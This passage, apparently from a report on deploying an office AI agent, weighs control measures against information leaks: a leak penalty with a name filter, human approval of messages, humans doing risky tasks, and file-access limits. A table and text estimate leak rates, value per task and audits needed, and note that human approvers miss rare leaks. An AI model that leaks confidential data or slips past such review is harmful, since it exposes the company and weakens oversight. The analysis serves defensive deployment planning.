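Such measures can also add to the effect of training. Gurung and colleagues combined their leak penalty with a filter that removed every name from web searches. Leaks fell from 6.5% to 1.1% of tasks, while the share of tasks solved fell from 58.1% to 52.6%.

The effects on the office agent depend on which number changes. In the table below, human approval costs 0.1 per risky task and catches 90% of leaks. Removing the agent's access to the most sensitive files cuts the average harm of a leak by 90%, not counting the cost of having humans do the tasks that need those files.

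| Measure | p | C | Value per task | Clean audits needed to show that the agent breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | −1 | 60,000 |
| A human approves messages on risky tasks | 1 in 36,000 | 20,000 | 0.44 | 60,000 |
| A human does the risky tasks | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.59 | 60,000 |
| The agent can't open the most sensitive files | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 6,000 |
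| A human does the risky tasks, and the agent can't open the most sensitive files | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6,000 |

Approval is weaker than it looks, because people overlook rare problems. Radiologists in the clinic caught only 70% of planted cancers. If the approvers caught the same share of leaks, the value per task would drop from 0.44 to 0.12. Sending links that the company can cancel after a leak would also do little for C, because someone has to notice the leak before the company can cancel the link.

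Lowering C also makes the agent easier to test. The company needs about 3C clean audits to show that the agent breaks even, so 2,000 audits are enough only if a leak cancels out the value of no more than about 670 tasks.
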